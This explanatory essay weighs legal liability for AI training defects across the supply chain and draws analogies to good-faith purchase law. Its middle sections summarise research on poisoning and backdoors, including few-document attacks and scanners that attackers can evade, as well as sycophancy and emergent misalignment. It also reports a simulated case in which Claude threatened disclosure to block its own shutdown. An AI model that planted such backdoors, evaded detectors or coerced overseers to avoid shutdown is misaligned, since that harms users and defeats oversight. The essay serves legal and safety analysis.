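# Should Companies That Deploy AI Models Be Liable for Defects from Training?

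## How a model reaches its users, and what can go wrong in training

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence run a model that somebody else trained. A bank, school or hospital rents or downloads the model, often as part of another firm's product, and uses it under its own name. Sometimes the model arrives with a training-stage defect, which is a fault introduced during training. The legal question is whether liability for the resulting harm should fall on the organisation that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, or the organisation that deployed the product.

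The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so the rest build on what those few produce. Lawyers have met similar problems with other goods that are a little like a trained model. A car maker that fits a brake part with a hidden crack may have to compensate people injured in a resulting crash, and a dealer who unknowingly buys a stolen painting may have to give it back.

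### The chain from data to patient

A hypothetical group of clinics has a triage assistant on its website. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant tells them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The clinics bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on a model it licenses from a large AI company.

The chain begins with data suppliers. Some sell text or images under contract, but many more are people who wrote something on a web page and don't know that anyone collected it. The AI company is the developer, which trains the general-purpose model. The software firm is the integrator, which builds a product on the developer's model and may train the model further. The clinics are the deployers, because they use the finished system under their own authority. The chain ends with the affected person, here a patient, who chose none of the others except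 perhaps the clinic.

Writers do not agree on these names. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the firm in the middle and "user" for the organisation at the end, while the European Union's AI Act uses its own terms, "provider" and "deployer". So "deployer liability" can mean liability for the software firm in one paper and for the clinics in another.

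Companies in real supply chains can also have overlapping roles. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer. Its maker bought a voice-recognition model from another company so that doctors could dictate comments, and both the maker and its hospital customers process patients' data to train and run the models. The hospital therefore supplies data as well as deploying the tool. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two integrators that adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data, in a kind of supply chain where the developer provides both the model and the computers for the extra training. If the triage assistant was built this way, a training-stage defect could come from the AI company's training or the software firm's, and both companies might have used the same computers.

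Each company in the chain knows only part of what could go wrong. Older AI systems mostly did one job, such as scoring loan applications. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developer and customer often built these systems together, so both could foresee the likely harms. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a clinic is using it for triage, and the clinic knows its patients but almost nothing about how the model was trained. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for this ignorance. Firms further up the chain may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not know about the risk either. Or the risk may come from how separate parts work together, and appear only when someone uses the finished system.

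A clinic would struggle to tell a training defect from a clash between parts. According to *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025), people outside the company that sells a "model" often cannot tell whether it is a single trained object or a bundle that includes parts programmers wrote by hand. Showing that the fault lay in the training is only the first step in a dispute, and even that may require evidence that only the developer holds.

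### What training does

A developer first collects and filters an enormous quantity of text, images or audio. In pretraining, a language model predicts missing words in passages of text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good triage conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the developer has the model write answers to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Nobody writes a rule for handling chest pain during this process, so if the finished model understates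 chest pain, the error comes from weights set by many small adjustments and can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

### Renting a model or holding a copy

How a model is released matters almost as much as who trained it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release options. At the closed end, customers can use a model only through the developer's own application or by sending requests from their software to the developer's computers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model on those computers. At the open end, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

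A deployer with hosted access sends text to the model and gets text back. It can write instructions for the model and put filters around it, but it cannot examine the weights or keep an old version running after the developer withdraws it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer can change safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down. The developer can also watch for misuse across all its customers. A deployer that downloads the weights can test the model as thoroughly as its skills allow, retrain it, or keep using the same version, and the developer cannot see what the deployer is doing or take the copy back.

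*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It found that the new version flattered users, and on 28 April it began a full return to the old one, which took about a day. Users received the flawed version and then the old one without doing anything. The same could happen to a clinic that uses a hosted model, at least where its contract does not fix the version. OpenAI could not have reversed an update this way for users of gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. OpenAI and the websites that host models could have stopped offering the file, but existing copies would have remained.

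Most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish the training data or code, so having the weights is not enough reason to hold a company liable for every defect from training. A clinic could download the weights and still have no list of the books the model was trained on. Companies further down the chain may also have less access than those above them. If the software firm downloads the weights but offers the triage assistant only as a hosted service, the clinics can inspect no more than if the AI company had hosted the model itself.

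Casper and colleagues note that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, across several countries, which gives any one participant more opportunity to insert harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out afterwards who did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which build on open-weight models "inherit any flaws" in the technical sense. Whether they should also take on legal responsibility for those flaws is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the kind of flaw.

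### Three ways for training to go wrong

Training can give a model a misaligned objective, because it pushes the model towards whatever the developer rewards, which may differ from what anyone wanted. In one well-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this change, together with others in the same update, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model began to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive acts. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

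*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a starker example. The AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal inside a simulated firm, and emails showing that managers planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal private information unless they cancelled the shutdown. It had the right goal but pursued it by means that no reasonable user would have intended. Courts will probably see cases closer to the less dramatic thumbs-up button example than to this simulation.

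In version A of the clinic example, the developer's raters preferred answers that calmed people down. The assistant therefore understates urgent symptoms, and a patient who should have gone to hospital waits until the next day.

An injury like that is plausible. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on cases written by clinicians. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. All 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma produced 28 of the 33 errors. The test also made the tool pick one of four answers, whereas in an ordinary conversation it could have added warnings. The tool made no such error in 128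 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

The results also do not look much like what a reward for reassurance would produce, since 83 of 128 responses were too cautious when the right answer was to stay at home. The researchers suggest that extreme cases may have been scarce in the training data, and they did not trace the errors to any reward. Their study is evidence that the harm in version A can occur, but the cause described there remains hypothetical.

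**Poisoned data** is training material that someone has tampered with. It can produce a backdoor, harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In version B, a stranger plants web pages that pair an unusual phrase, such as the name of a herbal remedy, with advice to stop taking insulin. The developer's software collects those pages with the rest of its training data. The assistant then works normally for almost everyone but gives dangerous advice to the occasional patient who mentions the remedy.

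*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), drawing on a survey of the field, describes poisoning as a way to embed harmful behaviour that standard evaluation does not detect. It recommends that companies keep a record of each model's lineage, meaning the data and earlier models it came from. This record would help establish who handled the model and when, but would be unlikely to identify one poisoned page among billions. Unlike version A, version B also involves a deliberate wrongdoer outside the chain, who may never be found.

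**Unlawful inputs.** A developer may copy works without permission or use personal data without a legal basis. In version C, the training data included pirated medical textbooks and posts that the developer scraped from patient forums. The assistant may give excellent advice, but the publishers and the patients who wrote the posts still have a complaint, and most of them have probably never visited the clinics.

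In more familiar trades, the buyer has legal duties as well as the seller. Brown gives two examples from British law. When a business buys a marketing database, buyer and seller must both comply with data protection law, and when it buys a photograph from a picture library, both must respect the owner's licence. The buyer of a photograph plainly has the photograph, but it is much less clear what the clinics have when they use a model that learned from a textbook. Wang and colleagues raise the same difficulty for personal data. They think training on the data of EU residents probably broke the EU's data protection law, and they ask how a regulator should then treat a separate firm that fine-tunes the resulting model for a local purpose.

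### Four meanings of "inheriting liability"

The question of whether a deployer inherits liability for bad training can mean four different things, and a sensible rule might impose liability in one case but not another.

The most familiar kind of liability is liability to the victim. A patient from version A sues the clinics for compensation. Under negligence law, the patient must show that the clinics failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The clinics will reply that they could not have known, and the developer may reply that it never expected its model to do triage. Both replies have some merit, because courts generally limit liability to harm that a defendant could have foreseen. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove fault, but someone who sues over a defective product must normally still prove that the product was defective and that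 the defect caused the injury. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective components and software.

If a court holds several parties jointly and severally liable, each owes the victim the whole sum, and the victim may collect it from whichever is easiest to reach. Wang and colleagues say product liability works this way, with everyone in the chain of commerce liable to the injured person and left to sort out among themselves who ultimately pays. The rule spares the patient from having to work out who in the chain was responsible, but a local clinic that is insured and easy to find may have to pay the whole sum.

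A deployer might instead have to stop using the model, usually because of an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In version C, a publisher might ask for an injunction even if the clinics did nothing wrong and owe nobody compensation. If a court granted it, the clinics would lose a tool they had come to depend on. A single order against the developer of a hosted model could cut off every customer at once, but if customers had downloaded the weights, the publisher would have to pursue the copies.

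The third possibility is disgorgement, a remedy in which a court can sometimes make a defendant give up the profit from a wrong. The sum depends on the defendant's profit, not the claimant's loss. It would matter most in version C, where each publisher's loss may be small and the developer's revenue very large. The clinics' gain is harder to measure. Perhaps they saved some nurses' time, or paid a lower price because the developer had not paid for the books it used.

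Finally, a party that has paid the victim may have recourse, which is the right to recover some or all of the money from others in the chain. Suppose a court awards a patient $500,000 and finds the developer 70% responsible, the software firm 20% and the clinics 10%. Liability is joint and several, and the patient collects everything from the clinics. If the clinics can recover the others' shares, they get $350,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the software firm, and bear the remaining $50,000. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, they recover only the software firm's $100,000 and bear $400,000, despite being only 10% responsible. Some legal systems would divide the missing $350,000 between the clinics and the software firm in proportion to their shares, which would reduce the clinics' cost to about $167,000.

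## Which training defects a deployer can find or repair

How much of a patient's compensation the clinics should pay depends partly on what they could have done about the defect beforehand. Detecting a defect and removing it are separate abilities, though lawyers often combine them by asking whether the deployer could have prevented the harm. A clinic that finds a backdoor but cannot remove it has to stop using the model. A software firm that retrains a model for its own purposes can overwrite a defect it never knew about.

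Defects that show up in everyday use are the easiest to find. With only hosted access, the clinics could use written test cases to check whether version A understates symptoms, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health. They would have to pick the right cases, since anyone who tested ChatGPT Health only on stroke would have found nothing wrong. They also couldn't tell from such a test why the answers were bad.

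Testing is much less likely to uncover a backdoor. Suppose the trigger in version B, the name of a herbal remedy, appears in one patient message in 100,000. If the clinics test the assistant on 5,000 typical messages, they have about a 5% chance of including the trigger. For a 95% chance, they would need roughly 300,000 messages, and someone would have to check the answers.

### Poisoning takes few documents

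*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If that were true, larger models would be safer because they train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

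The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

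The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded. The software firm in the clinic example could face this problem if it bought its triage conversations from contractors.

These results don't prove that version B would work. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and dangerous advice about insulin might take more documents. The models were also small by current standards. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

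### Defects that nobody planted

Fine-tuning can also introduce faults that no attacker intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on largely unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven. A spot check could therefore easily miss it. They tried several training schedules, but none produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same level of success on the narrow task.

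Researchers found that a model's internal activity on test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so it may serve as a warning sign. A software firm that holds the model's weights could take these measurements, but a firm that fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service normally cannot.

In experiments on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model instructed to love cats wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers began to name cats as its favourite animal, though nobody reading the numbers would notice anything about cats. The effect depends on teacher and student sharing a base model, which is realistic because a firm may well fine-tune one copy of a model on another copy's output.

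Subliminal learning turns out to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, with 10,000 number sequences in each training set. They found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

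The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test with wolves as the favoured animal, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one in the training data, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. A clinic that tests a model with one set of instructions and deploys it with another may therefore miss a defect that appears in use.

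Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. But Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not give details of its fine-tuning procedure, so a customer cannot know whether the service uses a method that passes traits on.

### Scanning for backdoors

Much of the recent work on detection responds to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers deliberately built models with backdoors and found that several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the bad behaviour. A developer's statement that it gave a model safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

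Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor scanner for models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples and can leak fragments, so the scanner first extracts memorised text and looks for suspicious strings. It then tests those strings on the model. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and makes the output much more predictable. The user doesn't need to know in advance what the trigger or the bad behaviour is.

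In Microsoft's tests, the scanner worked well on backdoors that always produce the same response. It caught 36 of 41 models with such backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time.

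The false-alarm rate matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a company scans 10,000 public models and ten of them have backdoors. At the detection rate in those tests, the scanner would catch about nine. If it flagged 1% of the clean models, it would also raise about 100 false alarms, so any given flag would probably be wrong. A court would need to know the scanner's false-alarm rate before treating a flag as legal notice of a defect.

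Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The paper tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner by letting the model write freely 512 times, and only one sample was related to the backdoor. That sample did stand out under a method that compared the suspect model with another model.

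Some poisoned models have no trigger, so a scanner designed to find triggers can miss the poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of one such scanner on 18 models that had learned biased content about particular tasks. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content.

In *ToxScreen*, the largest of these tests, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with up to 70 billion weights. They made the realistic assumption that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison. Their best method tries thousands of candidate words and ranks them by how often each one sets off the bad behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases.

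That result makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. A deployer can't count on its list including the trigger. Three methods that searched without a list never recovered the trigger. They mostly found jailbreaks, odd strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it. On one model, 97% of random candidates produced the bad behaviour, so a high rank was no evidence that a candidate was the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model which misbehaves this easily is suspicious, and a deployer could reasonably reject it without finding any trigger.

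Attackers can also adapt to a known test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the weights without running the model. In two small models, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker used the same test during training to hide the backdoor, the method missed both backdoors tried. A scanner's success in one year may therefore be a poor guide to what a careful deployer could have caught in another.

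Deployers might do better by monitoring a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments on purpose-built sleeper-agent models in which simple detectors read the models' internal activity. The detectors scored above 99% at distinguishing requests that were about to set off the bad behaviour from normal ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Such a detector could block a dangerous answer even if nobody had identified the trigger. But clinics using a hosted model cannot access its internal activity, so the developer would have to run the detector.

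Hosted customers have weaker tools. They can use a trusted AI model to question the suspect one and study its answers, and Hughes and colleagues note that some compromised models will disclose, under the right questioning, that they were modified. Such an audit may find a hidden objective as well as a backdoor, but a clean result is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

The clinics could also ask the companies above them to explain the model's answers, but this helps less as the chain gets longer. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied products that combine several companies' models, where each company explains only its own part. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and explanations also got worse in longer chains in their simulations.

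### Backdoors that no test can find

Deployers cannot detect some backdoors with any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. It could then sell loan approvals by telling customers which small details to change.

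The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. The first proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. Ordinary applications fail the check and get the normal answer. An application with a valid signature hidden in its small details passes and gets the answer the company chose. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

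This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. But the proof assumes that the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. A bank that also has the model's weights might notice the signature check.

A second proof covers a bank that has the weights and even the training data. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers used in it. The bank cannot detect this unless it can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. This stronger result applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer. A follow-up, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), proves undetectability for networks that someone has first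 obfuscated, which means scrambling their inner workings without changing what they do, though the obfuscation itself might give a buyer reason to question the supplier.

These theorems assume a dishonest trainer. They do not show that honest mistakes are undetectable, or that every backdoor is. They also don't cover version B, where a stranger poisons an honest developer's data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their definition. The theorems matter most for the clinics if the developer itself is the wrongdoer. In that case, no standard of careful inspection could have required the clinics to find the backdoor, but the developer would be the obvious party to blame.

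A deployer can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a saboteur has made a calculator give wrong answers to a few secret sums, and you want to know 20 + 30. You pick a random number, such as 7, add it to one number and subtract it from the other, and ask for 27 + 23. You repeat this with many random numbers and take the most common answer. To fool you, the saboteur would have to corrupt so many sums that the calculator would be visibly bad.

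The trick needs a task with a simple mathematical structure, and the proofs cover only a few kinds. Nobody knows whether it can work for ordinary language. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, lists this as an open question. The notes also describe a way to prevent the fraud: the developer gives a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. This is still impractical for large models, and it would not stop poisoning, because a developer can follow the procedure perfectly and still use bad data.

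### Whether a deployer can repair what it inherits

*The Foundry Problem*, a Stanford Law School blog post, argues that only the developer can fix some defects from self-supervised learning, the category of training that includes pretraining. According to the post, biases, memorised private data and backdoors from this stage survive fine-tuning, and fixing them requires "access to and control over the base model". It concludes that the developer should be liable for them.

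The post reports no experiments on repair, and its claim depends heavily on the qualifier about access and control. A deployer that rents a hosted model has neither, so for that deployer the claim is close to true by definition. A deployer that has downloaded the weights has both, at least for its own copy, but the evidence is mixed on whether it can repair the model.

The language-switching backdoor in the poisoning study is the closest thing to a direct test. Souly and colleagues planted it during pretraining, and further pretraining on clean text weakened it. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, but the backdoor faded slowly and at an unpredictable rate, and few clinics could afford to continue a model's pretraining.

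Pruning, or deleting parts of the model, is cheaper. Hughes and colleagues tried it on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network. For backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, removing half of the attention heads (components that relate different parts of the text to each other) cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the model kept about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make a model's tone negative, pruning half of the model damaged the backdoor and the model's general ability about equally. When 90% was pruned, the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor worked more often than before.

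Even with a good detector, a deployer may not know what to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied 1-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight models that switched language after a trigger. The researchers found internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features did stop the models from switching. The researchers already knew the trigger, and a deployer that doesn't know it has no easy way to check whether a repair has worked.

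Hopkins and colleagues tested more broadly how far later training can undo earlier choices. They trained more than 10,000 small image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier may learn to judge the background instead of the bird. The researchers penalised the base models for treating the two backgrounds unequally, varying the definition of fairness and the strength of the penalty. They then fine-tuned the models with separate penalties.

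Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness constraint, but the stronger that constraint was, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach. The choice of constraint for the base model also mattered more than the choice for fine-tuning. The experiment did not test language models, but if the results carry over to them, a software firm that corrects an inherited property might make its product worse in some other way.

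These results suggest that *The Foundry Problem* is roughly right about hosted models but too strong about downloaded ones. A deployer with the weights can sometimes reduce a defect from pretraining, but usually with some trade-off and without being sure the defect is gone. The post may also overestimate developers. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor themselves but still could not say with confidence why some versions lasted longer than others.

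A deployer can often prevent harm without repairing the model. The clinics could send every patient who mentions chest pain to a nurse, whatever the assistant advises. This works well for version A once the clinics know which symptoms the assistant gets wrong, but badly for version B, because they would not know which messages to intercept. Where neither repair nor a workaround is possible, the remaining option is to replace the model. AI News describes discarding a flagged model as the main option after a positive result from Microsoft's scanner.

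Version C, trained on pirated textbooks and scraped forum posts, is different because the model may work perfectly. The clinics might discover the problem if the assistant recites a recognisable passage, and Stanford Law School notes that language models can reproduce private details from their training data word for word. But the absence of such output proves very little about what the developer used. Whether removing the material from a model would also cure the legal wrong is a separate question.

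The table gives a rough judgement for each type of defect, first for deployers with hosted access and then for those that hold the weights.

| Defect | Find it: hosted | Repair it: hosted | Find it: weights | Repair it: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned objective that shows in ordinary use (version A) | Often, with well-chosen test cases | No, but filters and human review can limit the harm | Often, with the same tests | Sometimes, through further training |
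| Trait from narrow fine-tuning or another model's output | Sometimes, if tests match the conditions of use | Only by dropping the fine-tuned version | Sometimes, with extra clues from internal activity | Yes, if the deployer still has the earlier version |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase (version B) | Rarely | No | Often in tests, unless the attacker has prepared for the scanner | Partly, and success is hard to confirm |
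| Backdoor tied to a topic, or bias with no trigger | Rarely, unless the tester suspects the topic | No, but filters can help once the topic is known | Sometimes, but trigger scanners often miss it | Unreliable |
| Cryptographic backdoor from a dishonest trainer | No | Only for tasks with simple mathematical structure | No for some simple or obfuscated networks; unknown for most language models | Only for tasks with simple mathematical structure |
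| Unlawful training data (version C) | Only if the model reproduces recognisable material | No | Mostly the same as hosted | Uncertain |

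## When a good-faith buyer takes free of an earlier wrong

If a publisher complains that the clinics' assistant learned from pirated textbooks (version C), the clinics will probably answer that they paid a fair price and knew nothing about the piracy. Buyers of stolen watches and paintings have given the same answer for centuries, and courts have let some of them keep what they bought under the law of good-faith purchase. A good-faith purchaser is someone who gives value for a thing, honestly and without notice of another person's claim to it. When the law protects such a buyer, the original owner can't get the thing back and has to pursue whoever took it.

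### Stolen goods and goods obtained by fraud

By default, nobody can pass on a better title, meaning legal ownership, than they have. Lawyers call this rule *nemo dat*. Merryman's *The Good Faith Acquisition of Stolen Art* describes the case of Edward Elicofon, a Brooklyn lawyer who bought two paintings from an American serviceman in 1946. They turned out to be works by Albrecht Dürer that belonged to a museum in Weimar and had been stolen from a German castle the year before. A US court ruled for the museum, although Elicofon had bought the paintings in good faith. Under the usual American rule, the owner of stolen goods also doesn't have to compensate the buyer.

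The law treats fraud differently from theft. Open Casebook's *Good-Faith Purchasers*, a set of teaching materials, includes a 1992 Texas case about a gold Rolex. Steve Sitton bought it from a jeweller for $9,438.50 with a forged cheque, and the next day he offered it to Eddie Kotis, a used-car dealer, who bought it for $3,550. The court held that Sitton had a voidable title, because the jeweller had been deceived but had handed over the watch willingly. The jeweller could cancel the sale on discovering the fraud, but until then Sitton could pass good title to a good-faith buyer. If Sitton had robbed the shop at gunpoint, his title would have been void, and no later buyer, however honest, could have kept the watch.

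A buyer might find this distinction odd, since a watch looks the same whether the seller stole it or swindled someone out of it. The usual justification, given in *Monsanto v. Bayer*, a Department of Justice brief to the US Supreme Court, is that the original seller is in the best position to prevent a fraud. Later buyers would waste a lot of effort if they had to find out how everyone before them got the goods.

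In version C, the developer looks more like a robber than a swindler, because the publishers never handed over anything willingly. A developer that licensed a publisher's textbooks by lying about what it would do with them would be closer to a swindler. If courts applied this distinction to training data, the lying developer's customers would be better off than customers of the developer that used pirated copies, even though the two models might behave identically and the clinics couldn't tell which kind they had. The comparison with goods is also loose, because a publisher still has its book after someone copies it.

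### Dealers and open markets

An owner can also lose goods by leaving them with a dealer who sells them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model law behind most US state rules on sales, leaving goods with a merchant who deals in goods of that kind gives the merchant power to sell them. If you leave your watch for repair with a jeweller who also sells watches, and the jeweller sells it to an ordinary customer, the customer keeps it and you have to sue the jeweller, even if you told the jeweller not to sell it.

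English law is narrower. Tettenborn (2018), in *Transfer of Chattels by Non-Owners*, explains that the owner must have left the goods with the dealer for sale or as security for a loan. Someone who buys a watch that was left for repair therefore isn't protected, even though the buyer can't know why the dealer has it. Tettenborn thinks the English exceptions are an unpredictable mess, and would replace them with a general rule that anyone who voluntarily entrusts goods to another person takes the risk of that person's dishonesty.

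Until 1995, England also had a rule called market overt, which let honest buyers at certain open markets keep what they bought, even if it was stolen. In 1993 a man took a Gainsborough and a Reynolds to Sotheby's. He had bought the two paintings at Bermondsey Market for £145. Thieves had taken them from Lincoln's Inn, one of London's legal societies, but the buyer owned them under the rule. The art world was outraged, and Parliament abolished the rule soon afterwards.

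Other countries give good-faith buyers more protection. In Italy, a good-faith buyer becomes the owner even of stolen goods. France lets the owner recover a stolen work but makes the owner compensate the buyer. Merryman describes a case in which thieves stole Japanese artworks from an English collection and took them to Italy, where a collector bought them in good faith and later sent them to Christie's in London. The English court applied Italian law because the sale had happened in Italy, and the Italian collector won. AI supply chains often cross several borders, so a good-faith defence for models, if one existed, might depend on where each company signed its contract.

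### Honesty and notice

Kotis lost his case even though Sitton had the power to give him good title. He knew what a Rolex was worth, and he had paid about half of what the jeweller's president considered reasonable. When he rang the shop, he at first wouldn't say who he was, then claimed not to have the watch. Under Texas law at the time, good faith depended on what a buyer actually believed, however unreasonable, but the court said this did not excuse wilfully ignoring suspicious facts.

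The UCC used to define good faith simply as honesty. The ALI and NCCUSL's *Official Comments to Article 1* explain that its sales chapter also required merchants to follow reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. An international convention on stolen cultural objects, which Merryman discusses, is stricter. A buyer who has to return an object gets compensation only if they had no reason to know it was stolen and can prove due diligence.

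A buyer can also have notice of another person's claim without knowing about it. Actual notice means the buyer knew about the claim. Constructive notice means the law treats the buyer as knowing, usually because the claim was in a public record. For example, if a company buys a US patent and records the purchase on time, anyone who later buys the same patent from the same seller loses, even if they never looked at the record. Inquiry notice arises when the facts would make a reasonable person ask questions. The law then treats the buyer as knowing whatever those questions would have uncovered.

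These tests are hard to apply to a trained model. Many developers give model weights away, so a very low price is not the warning sign it was for the Rolex. A developer's refusal to describe its training data is weak grounds for suspicion, because most developers refuse. Even if the clinics had a duty to ask, they would learn only what the developer chose to tell them, because testing a model reveals very little about which books it learned from. A court could reasonably hold a large software firm to a higher standard than a clinic, since the firm can make answers a condition of a valuable contract.

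### Promises to pay and the Holder Rule

The law came to protect good-faith buyers most strongly when they bought promises to pay. Suppose a merchant buys wine with a signed promise to pay £200 in three months. The wine seller uses the promise to buy a gold chain, and the jeweller passes the promise on to a lender. The wine turns out to be vinegar. The merchant must still pay the lender the £200, and then sue the wine seller, if the lender is a "holder in due course", which means roughly that it took the promise for value, honestly and without notice of any problem. A few defences still work against such a holder, such as that the merchant signed under duress.

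The rule lets people treat a promise to pay almost like cash. Lord Mansfield gave this reason in 1758, when he protected the honest holder of a banknote. If a lender had to taste the wine before accepting the buyer's promise to pay for it, the lender would refuse.

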